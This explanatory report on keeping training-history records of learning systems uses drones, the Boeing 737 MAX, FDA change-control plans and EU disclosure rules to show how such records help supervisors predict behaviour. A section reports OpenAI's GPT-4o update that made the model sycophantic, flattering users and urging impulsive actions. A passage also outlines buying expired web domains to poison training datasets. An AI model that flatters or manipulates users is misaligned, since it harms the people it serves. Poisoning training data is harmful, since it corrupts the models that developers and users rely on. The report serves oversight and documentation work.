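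More recent work also finds that people predict AI systems poorly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the internal activity of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to estimate which maths problems it would get wrong. The more reasoning the model did, the less these estimates matched the problems' difficulty for students. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

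A supervisor who has watched a drone weave through a forest may assume that it can cross an open lake, since that would be easier for a human pilot. The record entry "never trained over water" contradicts this assumption. These studies suggest that supervisors of capable systems need such corrections, but they don't show that people would abandon the assumption after reading one.

### Reading compared with practice

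In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, one practice round helped people on the quiz about as much as reading six pages of documentation. The two groups may have learned different things. The practice group did best on the question about detours, which they could have seen the program make, but typically did not understand how it selected targets. They were also more comfortable with the automatic mode. Eight of them said it was effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in those groups were reluctant to use it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once points were at stake. Eight people who read the documentation said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

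Experience does not always correct a wrong mental model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Their mental models remained incomplete, particularly about the agent's strengths and weaknesses. Practice also covers only the conditions people encounter, so a supervisor could fly with the drone for a month without seeing how it handles a strong gust.

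Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured training and free experimentation. An exploratory result from Cabrera and colleagues gives this some support. People who saw warnings became more accurate as they worked through the review and bird tasks, so the warnings may have helped them learn from experience.

None of these experiments varied how much time people had. Anik and Bunt's participants spent an average of 31 minutes on four explanations and their questionnaires, or nearly eight minutes per system. A supervisor whose drone is approaching a line of pylons has only seconds. The players who found the program's formulas too complex could read about them before the game began, which suggests that time to read beforehand does not help much if the information is hard to apply later.

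The evidence on expertise is also thin. Among the readers and the practice group, people with experience of AI scored 1.45 on the quiz and people without it scored 2.11. In the control group, the experienced people scored higher, 1.69 against 1.14. Bowers and colleagues suspect that experienced participants assumed the program worked like others they knew. These subgroups were small, and the difference in the control group was not statistically significant.

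In Anik and Bunt's study, four of the nine participants with machine learning experience thought the explanations would be more useful to people with that experience. None of the other 18 participants shared this concern. Nearly all the participants said the explanations were easy to understand, but Anik and Bunt did not test whether the participants had understood them. Yurkovich's Marines were the only military operators in any of these experiments, and he did not give them a record to read.

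### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave supervisors a learning system's training history and asked them to predict what it would do in novel situations. A researcher could test this by training two drones, one with gusts in its simulator and one without, that score equally well on the standard tests. If only one drone could then handle a gust beside a building, supervisors who had seen only the test scores would have to guess which one, but those who had read the training histories might be able to tell. Using pairs of drones would also keep supervisors from scoring well by always predicting failure, because they would be wrong about one drone in each pair.

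The same training can lead to different behaviour, so the researcher should train several copies of each drone with different random seeds and score each forecast against the share of copies that show the predicted behaviour.

Working supervisors would then join one of four groups, all of which would see the test scores:

- One group would receive nothing else.
- One would receive a one-page summary based on the training history.
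- One would receive a page of true but irrelevant facts, such as the model of computer that ran the training.
- One would practise with the drones for as long as the others spent reading.

The irrelevant page would measure false confidence. If its readers became surer of their predictions but no more accurate, the cause would be having a document to read, rather than its contents. A few analysts should also spend a week with the full archive, as a separate test of whether it contains enough information for good predictions.

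For each of about 20 situations absent from the training and the tests, supervisors would give the probability that the drone would hold its course, drift, stop or hit something. The researcher would run the drones only after recording these forecasts. Supervisors would have ten minutes for some situations and thirty seconds for others. In a separate session, they would watch the drones fly and decide when to take over, while also doing a second task like the Marines' counting task. This would show whether people who predict well also intervene well.

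The number of situations each person is asked about matters as much as the number of people. Suppose that supervisors without a record predict correctly half the time, that a record raises this to 60 per cent, and that individuals' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 situations per person, a study would need about 36 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With three questions per person, as in the quiz by Bowers and colleagues, it would need nearly 150 in each group.

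The developer would then retrain the drones, and everyone would make a second set of predictions. Half of the people with a summary would receive a revised one, while the other half would keep the old one without being told which parts were out of date. The new situations should include some in which retraining had changed the drones' behaviour. If people with the old summary did worse in those situations than people who had never had one, an outdated record would be more dangerous than no record.

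## How can the record keep up with a system that changes?

A supervisor's knowledge of a system can go out of date even when the system gets better. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI adviser more accurate but its users' performance worse. In the experiment, an AI adviser judged whether objects were defective. For each object, players could accept the advice or work out the answer without it, and accepting wrong advice carried a heavy penalty. Players gradually learned which kinds of object the adviser got wrong. The researchers then replaced the adviser with a more accurate version. Players did better if the new version made its errors on objects where they already distrusted the adviser, and worse if it made them on objects where they had learned to rely on it.

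Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 93, including 85 of the original 90. Compatibility is 85/90, or 94.4 per cent. This is only slightly above the lowest value possible with these two accuracies, which is 83/90, or 92.2 per cent.

Suppose too that the supervisor had learned which ten cases the old version got wrong and handled those personally, getting nine right, for a team total of 99. If the supervisor keeps handling the same ten cases after the update, the system gets 85 of its 90 cases right and the supervisor again gets nine, for a total of 94. The five new errors all fall where the supervisor had learned to rely on the system. A supervisor who knew which seven cases the new version gets wrong could expect a total of 93 + 0.9 × 7, or 99.3. So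 the update can raise the team's expected total by only 0.3 cases, and it lowers the total by five until the supervisor learns where the new errors are.

Compatibility counts every case equally, so it can't show whether the new errors are dangerous. It also doesn't reflect changes in how a system fails. If a drone used to stop in mid-air when it lost its position and now flies on into a building, the change doesn't affect compatibility, because both versions fail on the same case.

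Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They proposed adding an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

total error = error on all cases + *λ* × error on cases the old version got right.

With *λ* = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users. On one dataset, the same method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9 per cent for one group of users and worsened it by 20.7 per cent for another.

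Later researchers have reduced new errors without eliminating them. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers to imitate the old model most closely on images it had classified correctly. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple reduced new errors by up to 40 per cent in updates from one generation of the Llama language model to the next. Both teams measured only models, so their results don't show how much supervisors would benefit.

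A developer can help supervisors without any of these methods by running both versions on the same archived cases and listing the ones that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If four of the five new errors involve utility poles against a low sun, the developer can tell the supervisor that in one sentence.

### What to record for each kind of change

A developer can change a system's behaviour without releasing a new version, and a system that learns or remembers can change its own.

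| Change | What to log | When to retest | What to tell the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Every component that changed, and both versions' results on the same cases | Every release | Where the new version fails and the old one did not |
| Fine-tuning | The starting version, the new data and the number of training steps | Every run, including on skills the new data left out | Which skills got worse, and which nobody has retested |
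| Learning in the field | Each unit's experience, with dated copies of its parameters | After a set number of flights, or when behaviour nears a limit | How this unit now differs from the others |
| Stored memory | What the unit stored or deleted, and when | When the memory outgrows the size tested, or comes from another unit | What it has stored about tonight's area, and how to clear it |
| Changed tool or instruction | The old and new versions, and the time of the change | Every change, including one by an outside supplier | What the system will now do differently, and from when |

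A fine-tuned system needs tests of its old skills because fine-tuning can destroy them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in the two-weight drone from earlier, which estimates its ground speed as *ax* + *by* from a camera reading *x* and an airspeed reading *y*. Suppose this time the drone trained in still air over land and calm water. The camera reads zero over calm water, so only the airspeed reading was correct in both places, and the drone learned *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

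The drone now overestimates its speed in a headwind, so the developer fine-tunes it on flights over land into a wind of 5 metres per second. On these flights the camera reads 5 and the airspeed is 10 (all speeds are in metres per second). Each training step changes *a* and *b* in proportion to these readings, and the error disappears at *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 0.6. If the developer mixes the earlier land flights into the new data, training leads to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 instead, as the table also shows.

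| Condition | True speed | Before fine-tuning | Headwind flights only | Headwind and earlier land flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, headwind | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Land, still air | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Calm water, still air | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the headwind flights fixed the fault but ruined both earlier skills. Mixing in the land flights preserved the skill those flights covered but made the other one worse. A larger network could learn all three conditions, and developers can penalise changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier skills, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. But they still have to know which skills to protect. A record of everything the system could do before a change is therefore the best source of tests to run afterwards.

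### Units that learn separately

Identical drones that keep learning in service come to behave differently. One that patrols a town may learn to keep well clear of walls, while another in the desert learns to take the shortest route. A supervisor who moves from one to the other brings a mental model of the first drone that no longer fits.

Separate learning also weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose twenty identical drones each fly 50 missions without a failure. With all 1,000 missions pooled, the uniform prior used earlier for the licensing authority gives an expected failure rate of 1/1,002. If each drone has been learning separately, a cautious authority might judge each one only on its own 50 missions, which gives 1/52. The right figure probably lies between the two, because the drones still share most of their history, but finding it requires measuring how far they have diverged.

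If each of the twenty drones flies three missions a day and learns from every one, the fleet produces 60 new versions daily, too many for any analyst to assess one at a time. The developer could instead limit what learning may change. For example, software could prevent a drone from planning a route within 8 metres of a building. The supervisor could then rely on that limit however much the drone has learned, as long as the drone can stay on its route.

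It is safer to let a copy of the system learn while the tested version continues to fly. The developer tests the copy and releases it as a new version, with a list of what changed. This loses some of the advantage of learning in the field, since a drone that meets an unfamiliar wind may have to fly in it untrained until the next release.

Stored memory can also make identical drones behave differently, so testers should run the system with an empty memory and with memories like those it will build up in service. A supervisor who sees odd behaviour needs to know whether clearing the memory will stop it and what useful information that would erase.

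### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests but that OpenAI had to withdraw. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

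The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without each change. Stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

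Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people who give ratings would probably score well, whether or not its answers were good for them.

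A careful reader of the training changes could have seen the risk without hindsight, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. With an entry such as "added a reward for user approval, no test for excessive agreement", testers would have known what to look for, though not how strong the effect would be.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. During those days, a user could have encountered the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o. A reader could not have explained the differences from a record that identified the system only by that name.

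OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to expert testers even when quantitative results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test updates early. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had put too little information in its release notes. It said it would include known limitations in future notices. That would help with faults OpenAI has found, but the company could not have warned users about sycophancy it had missed.

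### What pilots did not know about the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's new behaviour, but pilots did not. The case shows what people need to know once someone has discovered a change in a system's behaviour. It can't show how to discover what training has changed, because the 737 MAX's behaviour was designed rather than learned.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to make the MAX handle more like the older aircraft. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act again after the pilot had corrected it. After false sensor readings triggered MCAS, Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302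 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, listed the absence of MCAS from manuals and training among the contributing factors. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the US Justice Department's 2021 settlement with Boeing, the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed believed that MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing had extended it to low speeds, but these officials learned of this only after the Lion Air crash.

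The omission mattered because pilots were bringing habits from the older 737, where pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from automatically pushing the nose further down. Boeing disabled this response while MCAS was active, because pulling back would otherwise have stopped MCAS. Experienced pilots therefore understood most of the aircraft correctly but might, in an emergency, rely on a movement that would not stop MCAS.

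A notice of differences is for readers who already know the system. They don't need a new description of all of it, and may miss the one changed line in a long manual. The notice should identify which of their habits no longer work.

The record should also describe how a fault will appear to the operator. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause them, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that the failure would set off. Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly was therefore based on a situation easier than the real one.

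The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault and stopped it by switching off the electric controls for the tail. Their written report did not mention this, so the next crew did not know what had worked. A record of the design alone would not have helped them, because the fault was in that particular aircraft.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the electric controls, but this did not prevent a second crash. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), the crew of flight 302 switched the controls off but could not then adjust the tail by hand. The electric controls later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and changes to the software, which now compares readings from both sensors.

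For a new version of the reconnaissance drone, a notice might contain the following (the details are invented):

- Changed: near buildings, the drone now turns away when it loses satellite positioning. It used to stop and hover.
- How it will look: a sudden turn, possibly with a speed warning.
- Old habit to drop: do not wait for it to stop before taking the controls.
- Practised in the simulator: taking over during the turn, in light wind only.
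- Not retested: gusts, snow and open water.

The last line matters more for a learning system than it did for MCAS, because a developer who retrains a network can describe only the changes that tests have revealed, while Boeing's engineers could describe what they had written.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, is the current guidance for AI devices. Healthcare Dive reports that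 the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main review routes.

A plan has three parts: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains each part in detail. The manufacturer should list a limited number of specific changes that it can test. For each one, the manufacturer should state whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every device or only some will receive it.

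The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks and the triggers for retraining in advance. A trigger might be a certain amount of new data or a drift in the patients' measurements. If a retrained model misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not implement the change. This prevents a company from lowering the standard after seeing the results.

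In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the risks and benefits of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's update shows why the combination needs its own assessment, although the assessors would still have had to think to check for sycophancy.

One of the FDA's examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, does not fall by more than a set margin. In an invented case, the original monitor detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained monitor misses 30 of those 900 but detects 25 that the original missed, so it detects 895 in total. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from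 about −1.95 to +0.95 points. The retrained monitor narrowly passes because even the lower end of the interval is a fall of less than two points.

Its update compatibility, which the pass mark does not measure, is 870/900, or 96.7 per cent. If most of the 30 new misses are in patients with a particular heart condition, nurses who had learned to trust the alarm for those patients may now rely on it too much. The FDA suggests testing high-risk groups and difficult cases separately. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. A pass mark for update compatibility within each important group would make this check stricter.

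The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. Five updates that each lost 1.5 points of sensitivity could all pass a limit of two points lost from the previous version, and the monitor would end up 7.5 points less sensitive than the one the FDA had reviewed.

Users should hear about the changes too. The FDA recommends that the label explain that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. The manufacturer should update the label with each change, and leave out changes that are not yet in the user's version. Where devices differ between hospitals, the label should reflect the local version. The agency also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

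A licensing authority could use the same method for the drone. It might let the developer retrain the speed estimator on more flights over land, provided the drone passed fixed tests and still avoided obstacles. The developer would then avoid some of the licence renewals that Tate and colleagues expected after every upgrade. Gilbert and colleagues' Reward Reports already include triggers for review, but a plan would also specify what the developer may do when one occurs.

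### Learning that no plan can list

The method depends on knowing what will change. In another version of the FDA's hospital example, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer had not planned for this ability or set a test for it, so it needs a new authorisation before claiming it. A manufacturer would also need one before adding heat images to the inputs of a skin-lesion program or offering the program directly to patients.

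Some learning in the field can fit within a plan. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. A drone that adjusts its braking distance between fixed limits could probably fit within such a plan, because the range is small enough for the developer to test both ends and points between them, though passing those tests would not prove that every setting is safe.

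A drone that may learn any new manoeuvre from experience has no such range. The developer can't write a pass mark for a manoeuvre nobody has imagined. Repeating the old tests would show whether the drone had kept its old skills, but not what it would do with the new one. The old tests also become less useful when repeated, because developers who see the results many times may start to fit the system to them.

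Generative AI adds to the ways a system can change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such a device could change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval of information, safeguards, user interface or the software that coordinates them. It may also accept open-ended requests, which makes its intended use harder to confine. The manufacturer may not control all of these changes. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring might have to cover both the manufacturer's own model and the general-purpose model underneath.

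The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices in somewhat the way hospitals assess doctors, and whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the devices are monitored more closely afterwards. The paper does not set policy, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

Closer monitoring would suit a drone with open-ended learning, but the developer can add a new behaviour to the record only after some drone has shown it, so the person supervising that drone will have had no warning. An authority could reduce the danger by allowing open-ended learning only where a surprise would do little harm, such as over empty ground, and by requiring someone to test what the drone has learned before the drone uses it anywhere else.

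## Who keeps such records today, and can they be relied on?

European Union law already requires some AI developers to document much of what a pedigree record would contain. Most of this documentation is for authorities, and little of it has to reach the person who supervises the system.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed documentation rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in lifts. Before selling such a system, the developer must prepare a technical file covering the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises, its architecture, the origins and labelling of its training data, signed test reports, and changes during the system's life. This includes most of the ten fields described earlier, although the Act doesn't specifically mention simulators or the people whose feedback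 shaped the system.

The developer keeps the file for ten years and shows it to authorities when they ask. The organisation that uses the system receives instructions for use instead. These must explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight, but need to describe the training data only where appropriate. The organisation must also appoint competent, trained people to oversee the system. These people may know only what the organisation has passed on from the instructions.

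High-risk systems must log events automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. Logs could show how a unit that learns in service came to differ from other units. But if a unit has been learning for two years and its operator keeps logs for only the required six months, the logs from its first 18 months will be gone.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as lifts. They would not apply to the reconnaissance drone, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Civil drones come mainly under aviation law.

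The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on "learning assurance", which describes how a developer should control and document training. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and records how the model was trained. The developer then tests both the trained model and the version installed in the aircraft, and has to provide evidence that the model works on data it wasn't trained on. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning the guidance into formal specifications. The guidance assumes the model stops learning before approval, so it doesn't cover a drone that learns in service.

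EASA separates the explanations that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need from those that people need while operating the system. The agency receives the evidence about how the system was trained, while pilots and supervisors receive explanations of its outputs, along with manuals and instruction.

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must prepare a technical file for authorities and a shorter account for companies that build products on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from both unless the model poses a systemic risk. Every developer must publish a summary of the training content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* gives 2 August 2025 as the start of this duty and 2 August 2027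 as the deadline for models that were already on the market when it started. The EU's AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

| Record | Applies from | Who receives it | What the supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities, on request | Whatever the employer passes on from the instructions for use |
| Event logs, high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer or the organisation using the system | Whatever the employer shares |
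| Learning assurance evidence | Guidance, with specifications proposed in 2025 | EASA | Explanations during operation, manuals and training |
| Technical file, general-purpose model | August 2025 | Authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Account for companies building on the model | August 2025 | Those companies | Whatever they pass on |
| Public training summary | August 2025 | Anyone | The whole summary |

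The public summary is the only one of these records that a supervisor can look up. Its main purpose is to help people such as authors enforce their rights, and under the Act it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their leading models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but part of the fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, a Brazilian news report from October 2026, gives the same caution and still treats the 2025 edition as the latest.

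Companies averaged 31 per cent on questions about how they acquired their training data, but only 15 per cent on questions about the data's properties, such as its size, languages and subjects. Eight companies scored zero on properties, including AI21 Labs, which scored 92 per cent on acquisition. An analyst looking for gaps in training would need both kinds of information, because someone who knows only that a developer bought flight recordings can't tell whether any of the flights crossed water.

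None of the 13 companies disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their test data, so readers of their test scores can't tell how many of the test questions were new to the model. The companies did better on other fields of a pedigree record. All of them published a change log, and seven named the models from which theirs derived.

Records of smaller models are often missing altogether. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a public repository. Only 44.2 per cent of the models there had a card. Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training more consistently than any other, but often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which would be of more immediate use to a supervisor.

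The EU's training summaries were slow to appear. Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five by 12 January 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, to which two of them belong, listed 80 on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab had found none for another 46 models that it thought needed one, and it reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since nobody keeps a register of them, as Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*. IBM scored highest on the transparency index, with 95 points and full marks on training data, yet the lab could not find a summary for four of IBM's recent Granite models.

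The group grades each summary on transparency and usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages | Common Crawl, and unnamed sets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
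| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com |
| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models | Unnamed language, vision and speech models |
| Newest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Released in the EU | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Grades | C+ and D+ | C and D+ |

The entry on synthetic data is the most useful for prediction. Models can inherit traits from a teacher model's outputs, so someone who found a fault in GPT-5.6 could test Astra for it. Anthropic's entry provides no basis for a similar test. Neither company describes its rewards, the order of its training stages or the instructions it gave to human raters, and the EU's form has no questions about them.

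Maynard observes that the form's top size band no longer distinguishes large models from one another, since it would cover both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion. OpenAI also states that its entries on the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases of Astra, so a reader comparing two releases would learn nothing from the summary about how their training differed.

In one entry, OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler and gives the collection period as about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it can't have collected the earliest material itself. It may have counted pages that others collected, or used the dates on which pages first appeared. OpenAI doesn't explain the dates, and outsiders have no way to find out.

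Developers also publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and risks, but these describe training only briefly. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the parts on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it used a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data, which would describe most large language models.

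System cards can be more informative about the tests. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters for novel situations because a test built after training can't have been part of it, though the test may resemble something that was. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

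Documentation has to keep pace with releases. In early December, the Dublin group had not yet graded the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. By then, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place in one ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

### Models that anyone can inspect

Some developers publish far more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. The developers of this model, Apertus, also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Dublin group gave Apertus's EU summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

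Apertus is unusual even among "open" models, a label that often means only that people can download the parameters. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the detailed account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

An analyst with the data and checkpoints can search for a subject, count how often it appears, check whether test questions were in the training data, and compare the model before and after a training stage, none of which a summary allows. The best attribution methods also need saved checkpoints. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is open in the same way, so OLMoTrace can search its training text.

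But even when the records are fully open, most of the work remains. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Someone has to decide what to search for, and even with the right passages, an analyst may not be able to tell what the model learned from them. A good page of warnings drawn from a secret archive could be more useful to a supervisor than a link to a public one. But if the archive is public, another analyst can check where the warnings came from.

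### Why the records are thin

Developers have reasonable grounds to withhold some of this information. A company may spend years finding a mixture of data that works, and a rival that knew the mixture would save much of that effort. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also keep quiet about their computing resources because they see them as a competitive advantage.

Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. A company that names a book in its training data may give the author evidence for a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. It may therefore be rational for a developer to stay silent even if it believes its use of the data was lawful.

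Security can also justify some secrecy. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in a public dataset and put new content there for later developers to download. They estimated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of one large image dataset. For a military drone, a list of training locations might reveal where its operators expect to use it, and a list of untested conditions would help an adversary choose when to attack.

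These reasons don't explain why companies facing similar pressures scored anywhere from zero to 100 per cent on data acquisition. Wan and colleagues conclude that organisational choice is a core factor. One company declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, but the three highest scorers also sell to other businesses. A company that keeps information from the public can still share it with a customer's testers under a confidentiality agreement.

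Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information. Liang and colleagues found that 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face had cards. At that rate, if a drone's developer chose three models at random as components, all three would have cards only about 9 per cent of the time (0.442³). Developers tend to choose popular models, which are more likely to have cards, but even one missing card leaves the drone's record incomplete. It may be impossible to fill the gap years later, when the people who trained the model have left and deleted the logs.

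Documentation also takes time from people who could be improving the system. Another company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. The developer does the work, while much of the benefit goes to testers and supervisors elsewhere. This is an argument for making customers pay for a record or requiring it by law.

### Rights that testers would need

Porter and colleagues argue that defence testers need rights to a system's decision-making and learning processes, and to the data it generates. Trade secrecy can stop testers from learning how a system makes decisions, even when the design would be easy to follow. They report that this had already happened with several systems by 2020.

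A right to use information is of little value if the contractor never hands the information over. Under US defence rules, the government's rights in technical data depend largely on who paid for the work. It normally gets unlimited rights where it funded the development entirely, and narrower ones where the company used its own money. The contract also has to list what the company must deliver. For the reconnaissance drone, a useful contract would require:

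- the training data, reward, simulator settings and saved checkpoints, or supervised access to them
- permission for government testers to retrain the system and publish warnings to its supervisors
- a new record with every update, including cases that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right
- the same information from suppliers of parent models and other components.

The last item would be the hardest to obtain. A small drone company has little power to make a large AI developer reveal its training data, so it might have to choose a fully open parent model, even if a closed one performs better. Requiring these rights would also raise the government's costs or reduce the number of bidders. The government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, because afterwards it may depend on the only company that can maintain the drone.

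Porter and colleagues also recommend building data recording into each system, with a secure way to collect and share the data. Exercises and real missions would then add to the evidence, which commanders and operators could use as well as testers. The contract would also need to give the government rights to these recordings, or the government might have to pay for data from its own flights.

### How could someone check a record?

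A developer can protect a record with a digital signature. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents, and changing even one recorded wind speed produces a different hash. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed this exact file.

But a signed description can still be false. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company corrected a false statement about its training data in November 2025. It had reported that the only data it trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, was the public training set, but the mixture it used also included the public test puzzles. The published scores came from separate puzzles that it had not trained on. A signature on the original card would have been valid despite the error, though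 it would have prevented anyone from changing the statement later without leaving a trace.

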